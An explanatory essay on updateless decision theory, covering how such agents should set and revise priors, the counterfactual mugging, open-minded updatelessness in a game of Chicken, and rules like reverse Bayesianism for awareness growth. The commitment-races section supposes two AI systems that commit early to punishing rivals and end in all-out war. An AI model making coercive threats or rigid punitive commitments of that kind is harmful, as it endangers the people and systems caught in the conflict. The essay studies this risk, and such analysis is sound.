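# Is there an objective prior, and how should updateless agents revise theirs?

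## Updateless choice and why its prior matters

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, often when it is unsure what situation it is in. On the standard account, the agent assigns probabilities to the ways things could be, and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it would find that outcome. It calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Most decision theorists also hold that an agent should change its probabilities when it learns something, and choose by the new ones. In updateless decision theory, which developed on the web forum LessWrong from 2009 onwards, an agent keeps choosing by the probabilities it started with.

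Those starting probabilities are its prior. Evidence will largely correct a poor prior for most agents, but an updateless agent can be stuck with one. So it matters how such an agent may change its prior while remaining updateless, and whether there is some prior it ought to have had all along.

### Priors, conditionalization and policies

A prior consists of the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it takes any of its evidence into account. The textbook rule for updating them is conditionalization. As described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent assigns probability zero to every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. If an agent gives 1/2 to rain, 1/3 to cloud and 1/6 to sun, and learns that it is not raining, cloud rises to 2/3 and sun to 1/3, so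 cloud is still twice as likely as sun.

An updateful agent conditionalizes on everything it has observed and then chooses the best action. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each observation it might make. It uses its prior to calculate the expected utility of every policy, picks the best, and then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it actually observes. The forum user AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), summarized this as maximizing unconditional expected utility. Observations still matter, since a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, but they don't change the probabilities the agent uses to compare policies.

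Wei Dai proposed the decision rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), though the name came later. Dai pictured the agent as a program and each possible universe as a larger program that calls it. The agent picks the output whose consequences across all these universes it likes best, without needing to set any universe's probability to zero and rescale the others. In this first version, the agent chose one output for the one input it had received. Dai soon amended the rule so that the agent chooses a policy that maps every input to an output. Tyrrell McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* formalizes both versions.

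### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the standard case in which the two kinds of agent choose differently. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The offer will never be repeated, and the agent learned of it too late to commit itself by contract.

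Let *p* be the agent's prior probability for heads. Two policies matter here, paying when asked and refusing when asked. Refusing brings in nothing in either branch (a branch being one of the ways things could go according to the prior). Paying brings in $10,000 in the heads branch and costs $100 in the tails branch, so its expected value is

10,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

This is above zero when 10,100*p* > 100, or *p* > 1/101, so an updateless agent pays whenever its prior for heads is above roughly one per cent. With a fair coin, the policy of paying is worth $4,950, the figure Nesov gives.

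An updateful agent calculates differently. It learns from Omega's request that the coin landed tails, so it sets the probability of heads to zero. Paying then costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, whether its prior for heads was 0.5 or 0.99. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common decision theories, behave this way. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory by what it is evidence for. Both kinds of agent refuse to pay when Omega asks, though they would have agreed to the deal before the toss.

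The 1/101 figure assumes that each dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last, and that Omega never predicts wrongly. The second assumption is barely needed. If Omega is right with probability *q* whichever policy the agent has, paying raises the chance of the prize after heads from 1 − *q* to *q*. With a fair coin, that increase is worth 5,000(2*q* − 1) dollars in expectation, against an expected cost of $50, so paying is still the better policy if Omega is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

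Readers argued under Nesov's post from the start about whether paying is sensible. One defence asks the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega said it would have given $10,000 to anyone willing to pay after tails. The agent would then wish it had been willing to pay, and before the toss both outcomes were equally likely. The obvious objection is that the coin has already landed, and paying $100 now makes no good outcome any likelier. This objection holds only if the actual branch is all that counts, which the updateless agent denies, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds the updateless view.

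Another objection from the same discussion adds a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents who would have refused Omega. Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega then depends on *r*, the prior probability of meeting No-mega and not Omega. Paying is worth 4,950(1 − *r*) and refusing is worth 10,000*r*, so paying is better only if *r* is below about 0.33. An agent facing Omega knows that it has not met No-mega, but if it is updateless it still gives No-mega the full weight *r*. One commenter answered that a third being who does the opposite is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel. That may be true, but it is itself a claim about what the prior should be.

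### Why evidence does not repair an updateless agent's prior

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that agents with different priors will come to agree as evidence comes in. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem on this in 1962. Suppose two agents watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives probability zero to anything about the stream that the other thinks possible. Then each is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. Roughly, this happens because the ratio between the probabilities that the two gave to the data so far converges to a fixed number. Any lasting difference between their predictions would keep changing that ratio, so they must end up predicting almost alike.

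QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open course in computational economics, works through an example with a coin of unknown bias. One agent starts with probability 1/9 for heads and the other with 8/9. After *n* tosses with *k* heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 9) and (*k* + 8)/(*n* + 9), so the gap is 7/(*n* + 9) however the coin lands. It starts at 7/9, and after 600 tosses it is down to about 0.01. Agreement about the whole future comes more slowly. In a simulated run with a coin biased 65 per cent towards heads, the largest gap over all future events fell from 0.99 to 0.23 in those 600 tosses. (For a coin with one fixed bias the convergence rests on a neighbouring theorem, not on Blackwell and Dubins.)

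The condition about zero probabilities is stronger than it looks. Over infinite sequences, two agents can each be certain of something the other rules out, even if they agree about what is possible in any finite stretch. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* proves that if one picks two priors over such sequences at random, on a very loose understanding of "at random", the chance that they merge even in a weak sense is zero. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, add that rational agents can move further apart even when they share an infinite stream of evidence. So updateful agents can rely on shared evidence to bring their opinions together only if their priors overlap in the right way to begin with.

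In an ordinary problem, an updateless agent makes the same choice as an agent that conditionalizes. What it does after one observation has no effect on what happens in branches where it observes something else, so those branches add the same amount to every policy's score and don't affect which policy is best. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must give a probability of red before each draw and earns a score for accuracy. The best policy by the prior is to give the share of red balls among those left, which is the Bayesian answer.

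The problem arises when someone like Omega makes the payoff in one branch depend on what the agent would do in the other. Suppose two agents, one with a prior of 1/2 for heads and one with a prior of 1/1000, both see that the coin landed tails. If they are updateful, they agree about the coin and both keep their $100. If they are updateless, the first pays because the policy is worth $4,950 under its prior, while the second refuses because the same policy loses $89.90 under its prior ($10 minus $99.90). More evidence about how the coin landed can't resolve this difference, because they already agree on that. They disagree about how much weight to give the heads branch, which both know did not happen.

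### Revising a prior is not conditionalizing

If 1/1000 was a mistake, then, the agent will go on acting on it until it replaces the prior itself. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), call this revising the prior. They are concerned about AI systems that might commit to a plan before thinking of everything relevant to it, and they explicitly distinguish revising from conditionalizing. Conditionalizing only moves probability among possibilities the agent already has. A comment under *Open-minded updatelessness* on LessWrong gives a simple example. An agent has thought of only X and Y, so it gives probability 1 to "X or Y", and then it thinks of Z. To give Z any probability, it has to lower the probability of "X or Y", but conditionalizing never lowers a probability of 1.

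Macé and colleagues name two ways an agent can come to want a new prior. One is to think of a hypothesis that the old prior left out. Suppose Omega had said only that it tossed a coin, and the agent assumed the coin was ordinary and gave heads probability 1/2. Later the agent realizes that some coins have tails on both sides. If it now thinks it should have given that hypothesis probability *t* and split the rest evenly between heads and tails, then heads should have had probability (1 − *t*)/2. Paying is still the better policy as long as *t* is below 99/101, about 98 per cent.

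The agent may also reflect on how priors should be set. Perhaps it picked 1/1000 for no reason, and now thinks that two outcomes it cannot tell apart deserve equal probability. Its prior then moves from 1/1000 to 1/2 and it starts to pay, though it has thought of no new hypothesis and learned nothing about the coin. Macé and colleagues worked out the case of new hypotheses in some detail, under the name open-minded updatelessness, and left the case of new principles for later work. They remarked in passing that it is unclear whether any such principles exist.

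Either way, the agent asks what its prior should have been at time 0, the point of view from which it evaluates its policies, and it must answer without using anything it has observed since. If it could revise its prior using the observation that the coin landed tails, its prior for heads would fall to zero and it would in effect be updateful. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had earlier written about agents that race to commit themselves first, doubted that anyone can separate evidence from a priori insight cleanly enough for this. The trick coin gives some reason to share this doubt, since a two-tailed coin is the kind of thing an agent thinks of just after it has seen tails and been asked for $100.

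### Three things "objective prior" can mean

Reflection on how to set priors will settle only if there is a prior for it to settle on. People often call this an objective prior, but they use the phrase for at least three different things.

The strongest claim is that rationality requires one particular prior, so anyone with a different one is making a mistake. Coherence alone does not single out one prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after an agent has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, some coherent priors will make it more confident that the next raven is black, and others will make it less confident. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, usually including some form of the principle of indifference, which is roughly that an agent should spread its probability evenly unless it has a reason not to.

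A weaker claim is that a formal rule singles out one prior. Such a prior is better called "canonical" than "objective". The best-known candidate is the universal prior, which gives more weight to data that shorter computer programs produce. But a bad rule can also single out one prior. For example, the rule "give probability 1 to whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet" yields exactly one prior for every coin toss, and nobody is irrational for ignoring it.

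Finally, a prior might be objective because it matches something in the world. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai treated probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and asked what the weights mean. If many possible worlds are real, some might be more real than others, and a prior could be right or wrong about how real each one is. A later forum post, *What does probability really mean*, contrasts this "objective reality-fluid" with the view that the weights only measure how much an agent cares about each world.

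All three ideas give 1/2 for an ordinary fair coin, but they differ in the case Nesov describes in his postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*. He stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in the overwhelming majority, by weight, of the worlds in the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics (on which every possible outcome happens in some world). He presumably wanted to stop people from paying for the sake of real copies of themselves who saw heads. If "overwhelming" means more than 100/101, a prior that matches the real weights gives heads less than 1/101, and an updateless agent with that prior refuses to pay. Someone who had no idea how the coin would land would still get 1/2 from the principle of indifference, and an updateless agent with that prior pays. One of these agents is making a mistake if rationality requires one of the two priors, but not if it permits both.

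## A new hypothesis arrives during a game of Chicken

No agent can give a sensible probability to a possibility that has never occurred to it, whether or not rationality requires one particular prior. Macé and colleagues use a game of Chicken to work out what an updateless agent should do when such a possibility does occur to it.

### Why an agent might commit too early

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (keep driving straight). Each most wants to dare while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can only swerve or crash, so the first driver to do this wins.

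Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that many encounters between agents have this structure. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, because by then giving in has the better consequences. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to whoever commits later, so each agent wants to commit as soon as possible, even though both would benefit from thinking for longer. Who counts as first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments by the time it chooses, not really on clock time.

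Going updateless is like making many commitments at once, since the agent settles what it will do after every possible observation. An agent in a commitment race thus has a reason to go updateless early, before it has thought of everything relevant. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for dividing the gains from a bargain. Years later the systems meet and fight an all-out war, which they might have avoided if each had thought of the other's standard before committing.

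Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem. But he adds that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

### Chicken against a perfect predictor

In Macé and colleagues' version, Alice plays against a predictor and sees whether it swerves or dares before she makes her own move. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. The predictor knows her policy perfectly and chooses its best move given that policy.

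Two letters describe Alice's policy, the first giving her move if the predictor swerves and the second her move if it dares. Under *dd* she always dares, while under *ds* she does the opposite of what the predictor does. Daring after a swerve wins her the game, so we can ignore policies that begin with *s*.

If Alice's policy is *ds*, the predictor knows that she will give way, so it dares and she gets −1. If her policy is *dd*, the predictor knows that daring would cause a crash, so it swerves and she gets 0. An updateful Alice can't get 0. Once she sees the predictor dare, she swerves, because swerving gives her −1 and crashing gives her −10. The predictor knows that she will do this, so it dares. The updateless Alice does better because the predictor responds to her policy, even though it moves first.

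Now add another type of predictor, which dares no matter what Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call it "crazy" and call the original type "normal". Let *p* be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If she adopts *dd*, she gets 0 against the normal type and −10 against the crazy type, so her expected utility is

*U*(*dd*) = 0 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = −10*p*.

If she adopts *ds*, both types dare and she swerves, so *U*(*ds*) = −1. She should swerve when the predictor dares if −1 > −10*p*, or *p* > 1/10. In general, the threshold is the loss from swerving divided by the loss from crashing. If her payoff from a crash were −1,000, she should swerve whenever her prior for the crazy type was above 1/1000.

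Below the threshold, an updateless Alice sometimes dares when she knows she will crash, which looks like a terrible choice. Suppose *p* is 1/20, so that *dd* is worth −0.5 and is the better policy. If she then sees a dare, she knows the predictor is crazy, since the normal type would have swerved. She dares anyway and crashes, because the policy does well in a branch that she now knows did not happen. She would pay Omega after tails for the same reason.

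The crazy type includes predictors that dare by mistake and predictors that wrongly expect Alice to swerve. A crazy predictor also need not be irrational. Evolution might have given it a taste for crashing into opponents, or it might have committed itself because of some principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. Macé and colleagues concede that a crazy predictor may be quite unlikely in this exact game, but they think something similar is more plausible in bargaining, where one side may not have conceived of the principles the other side acts on.

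### The hypothesis Alice left out

Suppose Alice begins the game having thought only of the normal type. Her prior gives it probability 1, so she adopts *dd* and expects the predictor to swerve. Instead it dares, which makes her think of the crazy type. (As Macé and colleagues point out, she might have thought, for example, that the predictor did swerve and her senses deceived her.) Conditionalizing on the dare would require dividing by zero, because her old prior gave a dare against *dd* probability 0.

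Decision theorists normally describe an agent's history by what it has observed and done so far. When awareness can grow, the history must also include which possibilities the agent has thought of. That gives Alice three possible histories:

- *h*₁: she has seen the predictor swerve and is aware only of the normal type.
- *h*₂: she has seen the predictor dare and is aware only of the normal type.
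- *h*₃: she has seen the predictor dare and is aware of both types.

Actual play never reaches *h*₂, because seeing a dare makes Alice think of the crazy type. The model still needs *h*₂ because her original plan had to cover a dare, and *h*₂ is how she pictured that situation when she made the plan. Her full policy now has three letters, one for each history. The two policies that matter are *ddd*, where she always dares, and *dds*, where she swerves at *h*₃.

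A closed-minded Alice keeps to her plan at *h*₃ as if she had never thought of the crazy type, so her policy is *ddd*. She is consistent over time, but she crashes whenever the predictor is crazy. Closed-mindedness also doesn't always give an answer, because an agent might discover a rule of the game that makes its planned action impossible. Macé and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem, since the agent could be open-minded in just those cases or follow the possible policy closest to the one it intended.

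An open-minded Alice revises her prior first. Macé and colleagues say that an agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it should have had at time 0 over all the possibilities it is now aware of. The agent uses its current judgment to decide what that prior should have been, but the definition doesn't specify how. Macé and colleagues like the idea that an agent has principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities, and reapplies them each time the set grows. As a deliberately unrealistic example, Alice might use the principle of indifference and give each type 1/2. More realistically, she might ask what kinds of evolutionary process produce the opponents she could meet, and how often those processes produce one that always dares. A popular rule for adding a new hypothesis only preserves the ratios between the old ones, so it doesn't determine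 the new prior when there was just one old hypothesis.

Once Alice has revised her prior, she chooses again. Macé and colleagues favour a rule they call *ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness* ("ex ante" means "beforehand"). Each time an agent's awareness grows, it adopts an open-minded prior and considers the policies that agree with what it has already done. It then switches to whichever of these is best under that prior, as judged from time 0. At *h*₃ Alice chooses between *ddd*, which is worth −10*p*, and *dds*, which is worth −1, where *p* is her revised prior for the crazy type. She swerves if *p* is 1/2, because daring is then worth −5, but if *p* is 1/20, daring is worth −0.5 and she dares, as a closed-minded agent would.

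So an open-minded Alice is still updateless. The dare led her to think of the crazy type, but she doesn't count the dare as evidence that the predictor is crazy, and she still gives weight to the branch where a normal predictor swerves. An updateful Alice would swerve at *h*₃ whatever her prior was. The table shows what each version of Alice gets against each type.

| Alice | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
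|---|---|---|
| Updateful | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded, with a revised prior for "crazy" below 1/10 | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded, with a revised prior for "crazy" above 1/10 | −1 | −1 |

### How a normal predictor exploits her

The troubling entry is the −1 that an open-minded Alice gets against a normal predictor when her revised prior is above 1/10. The predictor knows that her policy is *dds* and that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and then swerve, so it dares. It would have swerved if she had been certain to stick to her plan. It widens her awareness because it gains from doing so, and she gets −1 instead of 0.

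Ordinary information can't be used against an updateless agent in this way, because the agent's policy already fixes its response to anything it might observe. But a new hypothesis changes the prior the agent uses to choose that policy.

Macé and colleagues turn this into a general definition. An agent is exploitable through awareness growth if, for some priors and some type of adversary, two conditions hold. The first is that the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. The second is that, judged from the new state of awareness, the policy the agent then considers best does worse against that type of adversary than the policy it considered best before. Alice meets both conditions if her revised prior for the crazy type is above 1/10. Against the normal type, her new policy *dds* gets −1, while her old policy would have got 0.

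A closed-minded agent can't be exploited like this, but its refusal to revise its policy leads to crashes. Macé and colleagues therefore define an intermediate version, *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness*. This agent revises its policy as an open-minded agent would, except where doing so would make it exploitable. In those cases it accepts only policies that it already found acceptable before its awareness grew. In the Chicken case, the only such policy is *ddd*, so Alice drives straight on at *h*₃. If she now gives the crazy type probability 1/2, she values this policy at −5 and an available alternative at −1. The problem matters in practice because every crazy predictor she meets will make her aware of the crazy type and then crash into her.

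Alice can't be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable here, because she can't tell the two types apart at *h*₃. If she could, she would dare against the normal type and swerve against the crazy one. Instead, she has to treat them the same, and the action that is best on average under her revised prior is the one the normal type profits from. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can change an agent's mind in the adversary's favour by making it aware of something, and the change is bad for the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this but good on average over all the worlds in its prior.

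Macé and colleagues consider only policies without randomization, and randomizing would reduce the conflict somewhat. Suppose Alice could commit to daring at *h*₃ with a probability just above 1/10, and the predictor knew this probability but not the outcome of her random draw. If the normal type has the same payoffs as Alice, it expects slightly worse than −1 from daring and exactly −1 from swerving, so it swerves and she gets 0. Against the crazy type she expects about −1.9, since she usually swerves and occasionally crashes. Overall, the policy is worth about −1.9*p*, which is better than swerving for certain if *p* is below roughly 0.53, and the normal type can't exploit it. Above that figure she should swerve for certain, which makes her exploitable again. If the predictor could also foresee the random draw, randomizing would give her no advantage.

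### Whether an open mind gives up value

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version, and think that the unexploitable one puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. Alice endorses her revised prior, they argue, so if she also refuses to follow a policy that does worse than another under that prior, she has to accept that normal predictors will sometimes exploit her. By switching from *ddd* to *dds*, she loses 1 against the normal type but gains 9 against the crazy type by avoiding a crash. She therefore gains on average when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which again means *p* > 1/10.

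One reader objected in a LessWrong comment that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual version of Chicken. Suppose Alice believes, at odds of more than a thousand to one, that she is committing first and that her opponent is rational, so she commits to daring. If she can revoke her commitment and her opponent commits in the meantime, she will back down. She would have done better with a commitment that everyone knew was unbreakable. The same reader had raised this worry about *Boomerang*, a proposed protocol in which commitments become binding only after a mandatory delay. Agents can see each other's commitments during the delay, and each confirms or withdraws at the end.

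The defenders replied that Alice isn't giving up expected value in the sense that matters. When she committed, she hadn't thought of everything, and by revising her policy she defers to a version of herself who has thought of more. The objector answered that the example works only because some opponents may be irrational, which is a large change to the game. The objector also said that Alice could have included such opponents in her prior from the start, or at least set aside some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. The defenders agreed that she should do so, and that it might stop her from making some bad commitments. But a catch-all doesn't settle what she should do when she later thinks of the crazy type in particular. She must still choose whether to evaluate her commitment by the prior she had or by the one she now thinks she should have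 had.

The two sides seem to be measuring value by different priors. The objector is right that a revocable commitment is worse by the prior Alice started with. But that prior gave probability zero to a type of opponent she now takes seriously, so it is hard to see why she should keep using it to judge what her commitment is worth.

Another participant raised a harder objection. Open-minded agents can influence each other's awareness, so each has a reason to do something outlandish that the others haven't thought of, to make them revise their priors and adapt to it. This seems to bring back the commitment race. A defender replied that open-mindedness doesn't make the situation worse. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, and had given them the same probability, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have dared against her then too. On this view,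 open-mindedness only gives others a reason to make her aware of things she would have wanted to know about anyway.

This is a good answer if Alice ends up aware of everything relevant, but an adversary may choose to show her only part of it. Suppose she gives the crazy type a prior of 15 per cent. Daring is then worth −1.5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. There might also be a bully, which swerves for anyone who would dare but keeps coming back to anyone who swerves, so that swerving gives her a total payoff of −5. If she had thought of the bully too, and had moved 20 percentage points of her prior from the normal type to it, swerving would be worth −1.8 and daring still −1.5, so she would dare. A normal predictor therefore benefits from making her think of the crazy type but not the bully. She would have wanted to know about the crazy type, yet knowing about it alone moves her away from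 the policy she would choose if she knew about both.

A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, a later post on the same idea (UDT is short for updateless decision theory), took the worry further. He argued that, in full generality, nobody can tell in advance which changes of mind are safe, because some other agent might punish any of them, including a change in which beliefs one endorses. The post's defender was willing to assume that no such punishment occurs in order to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory still did tolerably well when the assumption failed. The Chicken case partly supports both of them. Changing her mind is unsafe for Alice against the normal type, but refusing to change it hurts her much more against the crazy type.

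### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent that is open-minded now need not want to stay that way. Macé and colleagues think that it would want to make itself closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions held:

1. Staying open-minded takes more computation than following a fixed plan.
2. The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
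3. Its environment responds differently to the two kinds of agent. For example, other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

They offer these conditions as a conjecture. A rigorous treatment would require modeling what an agent believes about its own beliefs after its awareness grows, which their framework doesn't do.

The difficulty arises if Alice looks ahead before the game starts. Suppose she has still thought only of the normal type of predictor, but suspects that a dare might give her an idea that would make her swerve. Under her present prior, the predictor is certainly normal, so it would foresee her swerving and dare, and she would get −1. If she closed her mind now, she would get 0. Closing her mind therefore looks better to her, but only because her prior leaves out the type of predictor that would make this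 a disaster.

A catch-all hypothesis, that she has missed something that matters, could instead give her a reason to keep her mind open. Suppose closing it gains her 1 if she has thought of everything that matters and loses her 9 if she hasn't. Then she should keep it open if her prior for having missed something is above 1/10. But she can't know beforehand that the loss would be 9, because it depends on the hypothesis she hasn't thought of.

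## Dividing probability once a new hypothesis has been conceived

In the game of Chicken, Alice had only one old hypothesis to take probability from for the new one. Most agents have several, so they have to decide both how probable the new hypothesis should have been at time 0 and how much probability to take from each old one.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities and learns nothing else, the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses should stay the same. If P gives the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards, then for any two old hypotheses A and B,

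P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

As Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, reverse Bayesianism is attractive because it resembles conditionalization. Conditionalization removes hypotheses and reverse Bayesianism adds them, but both preserve the ratios among the probabilities of the others. If the agent later learned that the new hypothesis was false, conditionalizing would restore its old probabilities.

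Suppose an agent gives A probability 2/3 and B probability 1/3. It then conceives of C, which is incompatible with both, and gives C probability 0.4. The agent divides the remaining 0.6 between A and B in the same 2:1 ratio as before, so A gets 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and B gets 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

The rule gives no reason to assign C 0.4. It would also allow C to get 0.1, with A and B at 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.97, with A and B at 0.02 and 0.01. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, makes the same point about the rule in general. So even if reverse Bayesianism is correct, the agent needs some other way to choose a new hypothesis's probability.

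C was a possibility outside the old set, and philosophers call adding such a possibility an expansion. In a refinement, the agent instead splits an old hypothesis into finer ones. The old hypotheses still cover every possibility, so the rule keeps each at its old probability and leaves open only how to divide the probability of the one that was split.

### The singer in the shower

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes a case in which the rule fails. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents, and his landlord lives there too. You hear someone singing in the shower.

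1. You think of two possible singers, Bob and the landlord, and give each probability 1/2. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 1/2 to the proposition that the singer is a tenant.
2. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant.
3. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal probabilities, so by the rule they must stay equal.
4. But the probability that a tenant is singing is now the probability that it is Bob plus the probability that it is the other tenant. The two can be equal only if the other tenant gets probability zero.

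So you can think of the other tenant, but you can't take the idea seriously. An obvious fix is to apply the rule to only some pairs of propositions. Mahtani considers a restriction from earlier work by Steele and Stefánsson, under which a ratio must stay fixed only if the new hypothesis is irrelevant to the comparison. If the other tenant is singing, then neither Bob nor the landlord is, so those two must stay equally likely. But a tenant would still be singing, so the ratio of landlord to tenant may change. You could now give each of the three people 1/3, which seems reasonable and makes it 2/3 likely that a tenant is singing.

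Mahtani gives a second example with the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give 1/2 to heads, 1/2 to tails and 1/2 to the lion landing face up. Then you realize that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Under the restricted rule, heads and the lion must stay equally probable, so giving any probability to Stonehenge makes tails more probable than heads. If heads, the lion and Stonehenge each got 1/3, you would give tails a probability of 2/3, even though the coin is fair.

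In the flat example, the ratio of the landlord's probability to Bob's should stay the same. In the coin example, the ratio of heads to tails should stay the same, and only the lion should lose probability to Stonehenge. Yet the old probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both examples, so no rule based only on those can give the right answer in both. The right answers differ because of what you know about coins and flats.

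Mahtani suggests that you had an attitude towards the other tenant all along, even though the possibility had never crossed your mind. You would be astonished to find another tenant in a small flat you had visited many times, but not in communal lodgings you had never seen before. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates the change in what an agent is aware of from the extension of its beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of how awareness changes before anyone can state a rule for extending beliefs. On either view, the ratios between the old probabilities are not enough to determine the new ones.

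### Whether a new idea is evidence about the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson object more generally that a new hypothesis can affect the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they were planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their being just warm friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses has changed.

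A defender of the rule can split this into two steps. First your awareness grows and the ratios stay fixed, and then an ordinary update changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be an "odd, spontaneous learning event", since nothing further has happened for you to learn from. This matters particularly to an updateless agent, which must not use an ordinary update to revise its prior.

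Some made-up numbers show that the example doesn't need one. Suppose that before seeing anything you would have given an affair a probability of 0.1 and warm friendship 0.9. Suppose also that such a lie and visit have probability 0.5 if they are having an affair and 0.01 if they are just friends. After the visit, you compare 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the affair with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for friendship, so an affair is over five times as likely as friendship.

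Now suppose you realize that friends in this situation would be planning a party one time in ten, and that the lie and visit would have a probability of 0.5 if they were. The probability of what you saw, given friendship, rises from 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. Multiplying this by the prior probability of friendship, 0.9, gives about 0.053, against 0.05 for the affair, so the odds are roughly even.

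Your prior odds of an affair against friendship were one to nine throughout. Thinking of a party changed how well friendship predicted the visit, which you had already seen, so only your current odds changed. An updateless agent can make this revision. It corrects the probabilities its prior gives to observations under each hypothesis, then re-evaluates its policy for what to do if it sees the visit. But it must not treat the friend's suggestion as further evidence of a party, even if the friend might know something.

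Mahtani also imagines that the tone of the singing both makes you think of another tenant and makes that tenant more probable. An updateless agent would treat the tone as Alice treated the dare: it would consider the new hypothesis but not count the tone as evidence for it.

But this doesn't rescue reverse Bayesianism in the flat example. You chose 1/2 only because you had thought of two people, so the ratio of the landlord's probability to the tenant's should change in the prior itself. It is also unclear how much you may know at time 0. If time 0 comes before you knew anything about the flat, even whether it is a small flat or communal lodgings is evidence, and you need a prior over kinds of flat.

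### Why the usual arguments stop agreeing

In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) looked for a better rule for awareness growth by extending six arguments for conditionalization. All six support conditionalization as the response to evidence, but their extensions support three different norms for awareness growth.

Two of the arguments have the agent compare plans for changing its beliefs and choose the one it expects to lead to the best decisions or the most accurate beliefs. This works for evidence because each world the agent considers possible determines what it would learn there. But those worlds don't determine which new hypotheses it will think of, so it can't calculate a plan's expected results. The resulting norm, "Anything Goes", puts no constraint on the new probabilities.

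Another pair of arguments shows that an agent's prior should be a weighted average of all the probabilities its plan might lead it to adopt, a requirement Pettigrew calls the Weak Reflection Principle. An agent that violates it will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, or have beliefs that are less accurate in every possible world than some alternative. The principle does apply to awareness growth, but it rules out very little. Suppose you give probability 1/2 each to Jan being on the left and on the right. You may raise the probability of the right to 7/12 when you think of a distinction within the left, as long as you would have lowered it to 5/12 if you had thought of a distinction within the right instead.

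The remaining arguments use the old probabilities to judge the new ones directly. If the agent has only refined its old hypotheses, it should keep their probabilities, a norm Pettigrew calls Conservatism. If it has thought of something outside the old set, its old probabilities no longer cover every possibility, so it can't use them to calculate an expectation, and the arguments again place no constraint on its new probabilities.

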